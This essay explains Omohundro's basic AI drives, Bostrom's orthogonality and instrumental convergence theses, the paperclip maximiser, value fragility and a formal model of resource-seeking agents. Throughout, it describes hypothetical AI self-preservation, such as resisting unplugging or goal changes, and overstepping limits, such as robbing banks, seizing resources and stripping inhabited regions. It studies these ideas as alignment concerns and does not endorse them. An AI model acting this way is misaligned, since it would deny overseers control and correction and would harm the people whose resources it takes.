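# Would an AI driven only by efficiency, self-preservation and resource acquisition leave an empty universe?

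## The question and the terms it uses

In 2007, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the basic AI drives, which he argued almost any sufficiently capable goal-seeking machine will have, whatever its designers built it to do. The best known are the tendencies to use resources efficiently, to stay in existence and to gain more resources. All of these are means, since a machine saves energy or guards its hardware in order to get something else done. It is therefore disputed what a very powerful agent with only these tendencies would be acting for, and how much of what people care about would survive its activity.

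### The chess machine

Omohundro's standard example is a machine that only plays chess. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, supposed that its only goal is to win as many games as it can. Nobody has programmed it to value its own survival, but it can predict that it will win no more games once it is unplugged, which by its own standard is about the worst possible outcome. So it tries to stop anyone who is about to unplug it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that very smart people still dispute this argument, although his nine-year-old nephew easily follows it and explains it to friends.

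The machine also needs computing power to search for good moves, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013) concluded in *Rational agents have universal drives* that it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. Most matter and energy are beyond Earth, so over a long enough horizon it has reason to build a spaceship. Its goal counts only games won and doesn't penalize any of these actions. Omohundro (2009) said in *AGI-08 Talk* that the machine would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess.

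Omohundro stipulates that his chess machine can foresee the effects of physical actions, including actions that change its own software and hardware, and that it prefers some futures of the world to others. An ordinary chess program, like one on a phone, searches only through positions on a board, which don't include being unplugged. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from a research project at Utrecht University, objects to the whole argument on the ground that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers defined, so the program cannot, by definition, pursue that goal by acting on the world outside. That seems right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's machine is different because of what he stipulates. Nobody needs to build such a machine to play chess. The example stands in for any system that plans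 over the real world, and it uses chess because chess sounds harmless.

### Final goals, utility and the maximiser

Winning at chess is the machine's final goal, also called a terminal goal, which it wants for its own sake. Staying switched on and getting money are instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it reach another goal. "Wants" here means what the machine's choices tend towards, and doesn't imply that the machine feels anything.

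Terminal and instrumental goals can look identical from outside until circumstances change and a well-functioning mind drops an instrumental goal that is no longer useful. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't need to fear death to dodge a truck. It only needs to recognize that it can't fetch the coffee if it is crushed. If sacrificing itself were the surest way to deliver the coffee, the same robot might do so more readily than a human would.

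A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. For the chess machine, that number might be how many games it wins in that outcome. The exact wording of the function matters a great deal. The machine will have a register that records its wins, and if the designers write the function as "make this register as large as possible", the machine can increase the register directly, without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and refused food. A machine designed to maximise the register and one designed to maximise games won might play identically for years and still have different final goals.

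Besides a utility function, the agent needs beliefs about what its actions will lead to, in the form of probabilities. A maximiser is an agent that always combines the two by the following rule:

choose the action *a* for which Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) is largest, summing over all outcomes *o*

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome, or how much the agent prefers it. Multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its utility and adding up the results gives the action's expected utility. The maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

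Suppose that somebody tries to unplug the machine. If it does nothing, it wins no more games, so the expected utility is 0. If it resists, it has a 1% chance of staying on and winning a million games, so the expected utility is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. It therefore resists. U contains no term for survival here, and the machine prefers to stay on only because it has to be running to win. U also contains no term for the person unplugging it, so the machine has no reason to be gentle. If the engineers were certain to switch it on again tomorrow with the same goal and better software, the same rule would lead it not to resist.

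Omohundro expected real systems to follow such a rule because of a theorem that began with the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Under this theorem, an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising some utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. The simplest case is a circular preference. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will keep driving between the three cities, using up fuel without ending up better off.

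Competition removes some of these faults. Agents that survive and grow better than others become more common, a tendency known as selection pressure. But selection only corrects mistakes that currently harm an agent's survival or growth. Omohundro described a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper for hours every day for a month, mistaking it for a rival. Its ancestors had never encountered bumpers, so selection had not corrected the mistake. He argued that a machine able to redesign itself would look for such weaknesses before anything exploited them, and would end up close to a maximiser whatever design it started from.

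The last step is open to doubt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs, and may save effort, if it expects to meet no clever bookmakers or declines to bet. So the maximiser is best treated as an idealisation that capable agents may approach more or less closely.

### Omohundro's four drives

Omohundro described a rational agent as a device for converting resources into expected utility. The resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). What the agent produces depends on its utility function, which might value chess victories, profits or world peace, but the ways of producing more are much the same in every case. He named four of these ways in his 2007 talk.

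The efficiency drive is the tendency to get more done with the same resources. It covers better algorithms and better hardware, and also a balancing of the agent's parts, so that a little more space or energy would do equal good wherever it went. (If a larger heart would help a body more than larger lungs, the lungs should give up some room.)

Self-preservation is the tendency to avoid destruction and shutdown, since an agent that no longer exists usually can't advance its goal. It includes protecting the utility function from change. The chess machine would resist an engineer who wanted to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

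Resource acquisition is the tendency to obtain more matter, energy, space and time, because having more of them helps an AI achieve almost any goal more fully. The AI can get them through trade, or through theft if nothing in its utility function counts against stealing.

Creativity is the tendency to look for new subgoals and new ways of raising utility. Omohundro thought it pushed in a more human direction than the other three drives.

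Omohundro's list of drives has varied. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* distinguishes his 2007 list, which was about self-improving systems, from a second list he gave for any sufficiently advanced system. His 2013 version replaces creativity with self-improvement, but both the 2007 and 2013 lists include efficiency, self-preservation and acquisition.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A drive is therefore a default, which a designer can override by writing a different utility function. The agent will then act against the drive, losing some efficiency or resources. A drive in this sense is not an urge, and Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He observed that nobody speaks of a human drive to fill out a tax return, though doing so is useful to people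 with many different aims.

### Two theses about goals and intelligence

Bostrom's 2012 paper put the relation between ends and means into two general claims, and most later discussion uses his names for them.

The orthogonality thesis is that an agent could, in principle, have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent could have superhuman skill of this kind and use it only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

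The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build or how hard it would be to give an agent a chosen goal. Bostrom allowed for some odd exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He also did not deny that there are objective moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replied that the man might still plan flawlessly, which is all the thesis requires. Someone can therefore accept the thesis and also believe that a fully rational being would see what is good and pursue it.

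According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list of these goals, which overlaps with Omohundro's, consists of preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. The coffee robot's source illustrates the thesis with three unrelated final goals: computing digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping one's own reward button pressed. Factories would help with all three because they can make computers, diamonds or guards for the button.

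"Wide range" does not mean all, and later work has used mathematical proof to study how wide the range is. The thesis also does not predict an agent's particular actions, since a very intelligent agent may find routes that nobody else has thought of. Even self-preservation can take an unfamiliar form, because software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy as long as something with the same goal carries on. In some cases, an agent would change its own final goal. For example, if others could inspect its goals, it might adopt keeping promises as an end in itself so that they would be willing to deal with it.

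The argument for unlimited acquisition also depends on the agent's circumstances, and applies most clearly to a singleton, an agent with no rival able to challenge it. An agent may be unable to expand if others have already taken all the resources within reach. If its means of expansion are inefficient, expanding may use more resources than it gains.

### Paperclips, purposes and four kinds of emptiness

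In Bostrom's best-known illustration, from 2003, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and the machine's top goal becomes making paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom offered the paperclip maximiser as a thought experiment, not a forecast. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a summary of the idea, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to give a machine this goal and because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, so the reader can focus on the structure of the argument.

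The maximiser has a purpose, but it seems to lack a non-material one, meaning an end other than more matter, energy, space, objects or copies of oneself. The usual examples are love, beauty, understanding and well-being. In a talk in November 2007, Omohundro listed the dangers of the coming technologies and named art, music, love, beauty and religion among the things that might disappear, because they are not necessarily economically efficient. A non-material purpose need not be worthwhile, however. The chess machine's final goal is non-material by this definition, because a won game is not an object or a quantity of energy, but few people would be consoled by a universe devoted to machine chess.

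"Empty" is more slippery still. People who say that an AI might leave an empty universe can mean any of these:

- The universe contains no conscious beings, so that nobody is there to experience anything.
- It contains nothing that humans value, whether or not it contains minds.
- The agent that controls it has no final goal, so that all its activity is for the sake of nothing further.
- The universe has no purpose of its own, as distinct from the purposes of agents within it.

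A universe of paperclips is empty in some of these senses but not in others. It contains a final goal, because the machine that made the paperclips has one and has pursued it as far as physics allows. It may well contain no conscious beings, although that depends on whether the machine is conscious, which the thought experiment does not specify. It contains little or nothing that humans value. If the universe had a purpose of its own before the machine started work, it still has that purpose, however badly things have gone.

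A universe could also be crowded with conscious beings in constant misery and lack most of what people value. Or people could flourish for billions of years in a universe that has no purpose of its own. Many people believe our universe has no such purpose, and they do not call it empty.

The question is about an agent that has only these drives. The chess machine saves energy, protects itself and gathers resources in order to win games, and the paperclip maximiser does the same to make paperclips. There are three accounts of what remains when those goals are taken away. The first is that the agent has nothing to act for, because the drives are means and supply no purpose by themselves. The second is that any real maximiser would have some final goal, however strange, and would displace everything else of value in serving it. The third is that survival, growth and increasing capability are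 the only real ends, and that goals such as chess, paperclips or love have only ever served them.

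## The case that drives alone give an agent no purpose

Omohundro argues that each drive comes from a goal the machine already has. Removing the goal should therefore remove the drives too, and an agent with only the drives would have no purpose.

### The "obsessive paranoid sociopath"

At the Singularity Summit, a conference on AI in San Francisco in September 2007, Omohundro described a fear that efficiency, self-preservation and acquisition together would produce an AI that humans would see as acting like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He compared such machines to American corporations, which are mandated to maximise profit. The makers of the documentary *The Corporation* had applied psychiatrists' diagnostic criteria to companies and concluded that many of them behave as sociopaths. Omohundro did not include the fourth drive, creativity, in the warning, and hoped that this drive might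 give rise to music and love.

Omohundro's examples show how widely the three drives affect a machine's behavior. Efficiency affects even what it remembers. Omohundro argues that memories are useful only for improving later decisions, so the machine keeps a full record of what it learned from a tiger that could have killed it, compresses less useful memories, and deletes the record of an event that will never recur. It also replaces physical things with virtual ones wherever that uses fewer resources, a trend Omohundro said he did not cherish. To preserve itself, it stores copies of its utility function in safe places. It might also scramble its energy supply so that only it can unscramble it. A stronger rival would then gain nothing by seizing the energy and would do better to trade. The drive to acquire resources leads it to build fusion reactors.

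All of this depends on the utility function. The machine can't distinguish a useful memory from a useless one unless some decisions would lead to higher utility than others. So the sociopath in Omohundro's warning has a purpose, such as chess or profit, and is dangerous because it cares about nothing else.

Omohundro's remedy was to put the values into the utility function at the start. In a talk two months later, he said the utility function is the only way people can influence the long-term behaviour of a machine that can rewrite every other part of itself. He compared choosing a utility function to stories about genies, in which people get what they ask for and find that they wanted something else. He liked the example of Bhutan, which measures gross national happiness instead of gross national product.

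In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) also credited the drives with good effects. He wrote that an unchecked drive for resources promotes rapid expansion and imperialism, while creativity leads to new theorems and devices. The best of these traits could bring peace and prosperity, but the worst are those of human psychopaths. He thought people could influence which outcome they got through the design of the first systems and the society those systems operate in. On this account, the drives make an agent more capable, but someone else has to give it a purpose.

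### Aristotle on means without ends

Aristotle gave the general form of the argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. People make bridles for riding, and cavalrymen ride for victory. We can then ask what victory is for. If we wanted everything only for the sake of something else, Aristotle argues, the series would go on for ever, "so that our desire would be empty and vain". He concludes that we must desire some end for its own sake, and that this end is the chief good.

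Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, took the passage to mean that every man has, or should have, a single end. The argument about the series shows only that each chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and one chain could stop at friendship and another at music. An AI could likewise have several final goals, since the argument only requires it to have at least one.

The three drives easily form a circle in which each serves the next, and such a circle gives an agent no more purpose than an endless series of means does. Suppose a machine gathers energy to survive, survives to become more efficient, and becomes more efficient to gather energy. It has a reason for everything it does. But each activity can get value only from the next, and none has value of its own, so the circle contains none.

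Omohundro found a similar regress in designing his machines. A self-improving system has to decide how to use its computing time, which includes deciding how long to think about that decision, and how long to think about thinking about it. He told an audience at Stanford University in October 2007 that the regress ends because, at some point, acting has higher expected utility than thinking further. That comparison requires a utility function, so a machine without one has no point at which the regress ends.

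In *Politics*, Aristotle also discussed what happens when people treat a means as an end. He contrasted two ways of getting wealth. The natural way provides a household with food and other necessities, and it has a limit because a household can use only so much grain. Making money for its own sake has no limit. He explained that the end limits the means. A doctor aims at as much health as possible but gives only as much medicine as health requires, whereas if medicine were the end, no amount of it would be enough.

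Aristotle complained that some people make everything serve money-getting, as though it were the only end. They use courage to make a profit, and do the same with the skills of the soldier and the physician, whose proper ends are victory and health. His example in the *Politics* (translated as *A Treatise on Government*) is Midas, whose insatiable wish turned everything he touched into gold. The philosopher Scott Meikle argues that Aristotle's main target is the aim of getting wealth in the form of money, which many other pursuits share with trade.

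An agent with an unlimited appetite for resources has not necessarily confused means with ends. Aristotle's limit on means applies only if the end itself needs a limited amount of them. A machine whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible can never have won enough, so it may never have enough computers either. Like the miser, it might go on acquiring for ever, but it would do so because it can always use more computers for chess, whereas he wants the money itself.

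### What extra resources are worth

Suppose an agent has a 0.4 chance of reaching its goal, and extra resources would raise the chance to 0.7. Reaching the goal has a utility of 10 and failing has a utility of 0. The agent's expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4 without the resources and 0.7 × 10 = 7 with them. The resources are therefore worth 3 to the agent, and it should take them if getting them would reduce its expected utility by less than 3.

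In general:

value of the resources = (new chance − old chance) × (U(success) − U(failure))

The first bracket measures how much the resources raise the chance of success, and the second measures how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. If every outcome is worth the same to the agent, say 10, the second bracket is 10 − 10 = 0. The resources still raise the chance of success by 0.3, but they are worth nothing to the agent, so it has no drive to acquire them.

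Self-preservation disappears in the same way. If an agent values success and failure equally, it gains nothing by staying on and has no reason to resist being switched off.

Efficiency goes too, although this is less obvious, because efficiency sounds like a property that a machine could have whatever it wanted. Omohundro's Stanford talk included a small case that helps here. A machine has a fixed amount of memory, S, to divide between two programs, and each program runs faster when it has more. If the first gets *s*, the second gets S − *s*. The machine wants to finish quickly, so its utility is minus the total running time:

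U = −[T₁(*s*) + T₂(S − *s*)]

The best division is where a little more memory would speed up both programs equally. If it would help the first program more, the machine should move some memory to it from the second. But if U doesn't depend on how long the programs take, it is the same for every *s*. Giving all the memory to one program is then as good as balancing it, because one division can be more efficient than another only if something counts as an improvement.

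An agent that values all outcomes equally may still act, even though it has no reason to. Every action has the same expected utility, so any action maximises it. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how its designers made it break ties. It might do nothing, pick at random, or take whichever action comes first on a list.

The indifference also has to be exact. Suppose success is worth 10.01 and failure 10. The resources are now worth 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.003, and the agent will still take them if doing so lowers its payoff by less than that. A machine that barely prefers one outcome to another may therefore expand just as one with a strong preference would, as long as expansion takes little effort and there is nothing it would rather do.

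### What "only instrumental drives" could mean

An agent that ranks outcomes by what they contain has no final goal if, setting aside what the outcomes might lead to later, it never prefers one to another. If it does prefer one, something in that outcome matters to it for its own sake. If that thing is survival, resources or efficiency, a drive has become the final goal. Otherwise, the agent has a final goal that the description left out.

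Most people who describe a powerful AI by its drives probably assume it also has a final goal, even if they don't mention one. They might leave it out because, according to the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, it seems harder to predict what a superintelligence would ultimately want than to predict some of its instrumental goals. Listing only those instrumental goals doesn't show that the AI would have no final goal.

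An agent may also have reason to gather resources before it knows its final goal, just as a student can sensibly save money before choosing a career. Suppose an AI will learn tomorrow whether its goal is to win chess games or make paperclips, with an even chance of each. Resources would raise its chance of success at either goal from 0.4 to 0.7. If success at either is worth 10, the resources are worth 3 today, before the AI knows its goal. An observer would see the AI only gathering and guarding resources, perhaps for a very long time, but those resources would serve whichever goal it turns out to have.

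Someone could also turn a drive into a final goal by mistake. Omohundro warned his Stanford audience that a computer architect would naturally build a self-improving system to maximise its own performance. He thought this extremely dangerous, because a machine with only that goal would have no preference against harming others and would try to take their resources.

A learning system can make the same mistake on a smaller scale when it infers people's goals from their behaviour. Suppose an AI studies a well-run hospital and sees that the managers like to cure patients and keep money in reserve. It gives itself 1 point for each patient cured and 0.001 points for each dollar it holds. Curing a patient costs $10,000. Keeping the $10,000 earns 10 points and spending it on a cure earns 1, so the AI never treats anybody. Its mistake was to give money even a small value of its own, when the managers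 wanted money so that they could treat patients.

Once the drives are final goals, the agent also needs a rate of exchange between them, which it didn't need when they were means. The chess machine can decide whether to spend energy on stronger defences or on a new mine by estimating which would lead to more chess. An agent that wants survival and resources for their own sake has to decide how much risk to its existence it would accept to gain a star. The idea of a drive doesn't specify that amount, so two agents with the same three drives as their ends could behave very differently.

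Efficiency is even harder to treat as an end, because it compares output with input, and someone has to specify what the output should be. An agent could aim to use as few resources as possible, but the LessWrong Wiki lists that goal among the rare cases in which an AI may not pursue the drives. Such an agent would stay small and might well switch itself off.

These agents would leave very different universes behind them:

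| What the agent finally wants | What it does with a spare star | What the universe may come to hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing in particular | Mostly what was there before |
| Something nobody mentioned | Uses it for that | Mostly whatever the goal calls for |
| To own resources | Takes it and keeps it | A hoard |
| To survive | Takes it if this makes it safer | The agent and its defences |
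| To use as little as possible | Leaves it alone | Nearly everything that was there before |

An agent with no final goal has no reason to strip the universe of resources or to fill it with anything. If such an agent somehow came to control everything, the universe would be empty in the sense that its controller had no final goal, but it could still be full of people. An agent with a final goal that its description leaves out could both strip the universe and fill it, and whether the result would contain anything humans value depends entirely on that goal. If the agent wanted flourishing people, the drives would help it produce more of them.

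The agent that wants to own resources is the most like Midas. For most of its history it might be hard to distinguish from the chess machine, because both would spend energy to get more energy. The difference would show at the end, when one star was left and there was nothing more to gain. The chess machine would burn the star to play a last set of games, while the owner would keep it for as long as it could. In this case a drive does provide a purpose, though a bleak one. The philosopher Nick Land goes much further and claims that the drives are the only real ends.

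### Agents that run on habit

The derivation above assumes an agent that ranks outcomes, but many things that act don't obviously do this. The bird that attacked Omohundro's bumper was following an impulse. A machine might similarly have learned to gather energy and protect its hardware without representing any purpose for doing so.

One way to tell a habit from a means is to see whether the behaviour stops when it can no longer achieve its goal. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it is gone. A creature of habit would go anyway. We could explain the trip by the chocolate it got on earlier ones, but it wouldn't be making this trip for the sake of anything.

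Human motives do not divide neatly into final and instrumental goals, and those of some AI systems may not either. According to *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the human mind seems to use a rather ad hoc system to keep track of means and ends. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, used the messiness of human motivation as one of four ways to look for weaknesses in the framework. A woman who began saving because she feared poverty may still save when she is rich, and there may be no fact about whether saving is now a means, an end or just something she does.

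In the abstract of a talk that his company, Self-Aware Systems, posted in 2011, Omohundro introduced the rationally-shaped mind, a mind with limited computing power that a fully rational mind designs or adapts. He claimed that as resources increase, minds progress naturally from simple stimulus and response to learning, deliberation and finally self-improvement. In many conditions, he said, the limited minds show the same basic drives as fully rational ones.

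That gives the habits a purpose of a kind, but the purpose belongs to whatever shaped them. An engineer may give a robot a reflex to recharge so that it can deliver parcels. Delivering parcels is then the engineer's goal, whether or not it is also the robot's. Omohundro also described evolution shaping creatures to survive and replicate, and economies shaping corporations to maximise profits. Neither evolution nor an economy ranks outcomes as an engineer does, so it is doubtful that anyone has the purpose in those cases.

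He expected a utility function to replace the habits eventually. In November 2007 he said that if designers don't give an AI a utility function, the AI will choose one for itself. It is hard to see how an agent with no preferences could do this, since it would have no basis for choosing chess over paperclips. But an agent with muddled or conflicting preferences can tidy them up. If an AI's habits amount to a rough preference for gathering resources and protecting itself, the tidied version may well have resources or survival as its final goal. This is a second way a drive could become an end, and it doesn't require a mistake by the designer.

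An agent that acts only from habit could still do harm, even though it has no final goal that would give it a reason to take anything. Omohundro's own list of dangers included "grey goo", an accident in which tiny self-copying machines consume the whole Earth. These machines could strip the planet without ranking outcomes or wanting that result, because they copy themselves only as a consequence of how they are built, much as a fire spreads.

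It is unclear how far such a process could go. A fixed routine works only in conditions that suit it, and can fail badly when they change, as the bird example shows. Travelling to other stars would involve many problems that no earlier habit had dealt with. A machine that could solve them would probably have to predict the results of its actions and prefer some to others, which would again raise the question of what it ultimately wanted.

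### Whether means are friendlier than ends

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, propose building an agent whose top-level goals are of the same kind as instrumental goals, which are means to other ends. They think this agent would be safer than one with an ordinary final goal, because a means has to fit in with the rest of a plan.

The argument starts with a baker who wants to make one chocolate cake and cares about nothing else, ever. She has no cocoa powder, so she has to get some first. If the oven melted while she was getting it, she would mind, because she couldn't bake the cake. Once the cake is done, she doesn't mind if the oven melts. So the goal of getting cocoa, unlike the goal of baking the cake, comes with an unstated condition that she shouldn't ruin anything else the plan needs.

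Suppose the baker now works in a restaurant and cares only about its long-term success. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, baking it is a means to that success. She doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so she avoids wasting eggs or damaging pans. Other chefs are making other dishes, so she puts the eggs back where they will look for them. Everyone in the kitchen needs clean plates and empty counters, so she leaves them free, whereas a baker who cared only about her own cake might grab as many as she could. She also washes some extra plates when she is better placed to do it than the others.

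Her behaviour resembles corrigibility, alignment researchers' term for an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. She is predictable, keeps others informed and stays out of their way. Omohundro's account of efficiency supports the argument up to this point, since in a well-balanced plan, as in a well-balanced body, no part takes more than its share.

The proposal then drops the restaurant from the example and extends the baker's treatment of the kitchen to the whole world. If most projects need much the same resources, an agent without any final goal could avoid interfering with nearly everyone's projects, whatever they were for, by keeping those resources available.

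The baker leaves clean plates for the other chefs because their dishes help the restaurant, and she values the restaurant's success. If that success is worth nothing to her, as in the worked example, she has no reason to leave clean plates, seize the counter or share it. Even when she does value the restaurant, her consideration doesn't extend to people outside the plan. The researchers grant that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be perfectly happy to harm a taxi driver in another city.

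A defender could reply that the agent should value keeping useful things available to everyone. Such an agent may be good to build, and it would have a reason to act, but that reason would come from its new final goal. The proposal would then be a suggestion about which final goal to choose, not an example of an agent without one.

It is also unclear how such an agent should add up the things it is supposed to protect. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that a sum of instrumental values isn't meaningful, because it may count the same value twice. If a key is useful only for opening a safe with $100 inside, the key is worth $100 and so is the money, but together they are worth only $100. An agent with final goals can avoid the error by counting only what the key leads to. An agent with only instrumental goals needs another rule, and the researchers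 themselves list a precise account of these goals and their hidden conditions as future work.

The hardest cases arise when people need the same thing for different ends. Chefs in one kitchen share a goal, so they can settle a quarrel over the counter by asking what is best for the restaurant. But suppose one town wants to flood a valley for a reservoir and another wants to keep its burial ground there. The agent can't leave the valley free for both. If it favours whatever is useful to the most projects, it will choose the reservoir, since almost every project needs water and very few need graves.

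## The case that a maximiser would displace whatever it does not value

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect a superintelligent AI to destroy nearly everything people value as a side effect of pursuing its goals. It would need no hostility to do this, just as an agent that floods a valley to make a reservoir needn't have anything against the graves there. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser illustrates the same view. The agent has a purpose, and its drives serve that purpose very well. Because it is indifferent to everything else, it would use the matter and energy that everything else consists of.

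### Why being useful is not enough

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement. They imagine an AI that cares about a hundred strange things, or perhaps ten million, none of which it can best achieve by keeping today's humans happy, alive and free. They also assume, though critics dispute this, that the AI never has enough of some of those things. It would therefore rather not share the universe, because it couldn't use whatever it left to others for its own goals.

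In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if humans supply something an AI likes, it could almost always get that thing more efficiently without them. They are answering the common objection that the AI would keep humans for what they supply. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, believed that an AI that preferred to make things as simple as possible would love humans, since humans are such good simplifiers. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical, and humans make a lot of car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical than a person, or into a factory that makes wheels faster than people do.

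Suppose an AI that values symmetry has such a peculiar idea of it that it ranks human bodies above everything else. It could then clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible. Similarly, farmers who want eggs have no better source than hens, so they keep a great many of them, but most people would not want to live as those hens do.

Free and healthy people would survive only if they were the best available use of their own atoms by the AI's standards, and hardly any goal would make them so except the goal of having such people. The argument is strong if the agent searches thoroughly and can carry out whatever it finds, but weaker if the agent stops at the first arrangement it considers good enough.

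### What Yudkowsky meant by fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky made the broader claim that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with what he called metamorals (roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals).

He said he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings pursuing pleasures he couldn't begin to share, so he was not asking for the future to look human. But he thought such a galaxy would exist only if something wanted it and worked for it, just as a paperclip maximiser has to make its paperclips. If an AI destroys every mind that wants a wonderful future, nothing will be left to try to bring one about.

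Yudkowsky also claims that value is "fragile", meaning that losing a single part of human values can make the rest worthless. One of his examples is a mind that shares all our values except our dislike of repetition. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third cares about everything people care about except experience itself, so it makes real discoveries but there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether this third mind was possible, and that only some omissions would make the rest worthless.

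These thought experiments persuade only readers who agree that the futures they describe are worthless. Many people find a universe of blissful illusions sad but still much better than one full of paperclips. Yudkowsky did not give the full defence of his claim in the essay, saying that it relied on about three quarters of what he had written on the blog Overcoming Bias.

In *Losing the Future*, part of the supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a region ten thousand light years in radius where machinery encloses every star to collect its energy, and nobody is happy about it. A disaster on Earth could reach a few billion galaxies at most, not the whole universe, because space is expanding and nothing travels faster than light. Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that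 it would care about happy consciousness lower still. They call these numbers guesses and say they wouldn't be shocked to be wrong.

Soares uses a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* to argue that an AI with complicated goals could still produce nothing interesting. In the parable, an AI kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform dances that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are complex in the technical sense, since no two puppets speak the same lines, but the AI feels nothing and there is no audience.

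### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put the argument about resources into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, asking when an agent would interfere with a part of the universe it doesn't care about.

They divide the universe into *n* regions, each in some state. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its present state and that action.

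The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and some actions yield more resources than they use. The pool can include technology as well as energy and matter. For example, the model can represent space travel by making every action in a distant region ineffective until the agent has acquired a spaceship.

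The agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

U = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ is the final state of region 1 and U₁(*s*₁) is how much the agent values that state. The agent values only final states. It considers every plan its resources allow and picks one with the highest total value.

Suppose humans live in region *h*. The agent is indifferent to *h* if U_h is the same number whatever state *h* ends up in. An indifferent agent acts in *h* only for the sake of other regions.

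Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that produces new resources and replaces any it uses up. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later replace. A "free lunch" also needs no resources to start with.

Suppose *h* contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle. Then at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from *h*. This result is weak, since leaving *h* alone may be equally good if the extra resources are of no use. But if they allow a better plan for the other regions than any possible without them, every best plan takes resources from *h*.

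This holds even if the agent cares slightly about *h*. Suppose the best it can achieve in the other regions is worth 50 without resources from *h* and 60 with them. Let Δ be the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst states of *h*. If Δ is 4, the agent takes the resources, because the gain of 10 is more than it could lose in *h*. If Δ is 15, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

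But an agent can take resources from a region without destroying it. One that put solar panels in an empty desert would satisfy the theorem, and so would one that traded with the inhabitants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares needed a more specific example to argue that an agent would strip the region.

### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe example, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and turns the bit into X permanently. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with 1s in some regions counting for more than 1s in others.

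Suppose region *h* contains 0110, and the people who live there like it that way. If the agent gives no weight to *h*, and there are at least four 0s elsewhere for it to change, it will burn at least three of the four bits. If two were left, it could do better by burning them and using the energy in a region it cares about.

Giving *h* some weight doesn't preserve the pattern either. The agent then values 1s in *h*, so it might burn the first 0 and use the energy to change the last 0 to a 1, which leaves X111. In every best plan, *h* ends up with at most one 0. Only an agent that values 0110, the pattern the inhabitants wanted, would reliably leave it alone.

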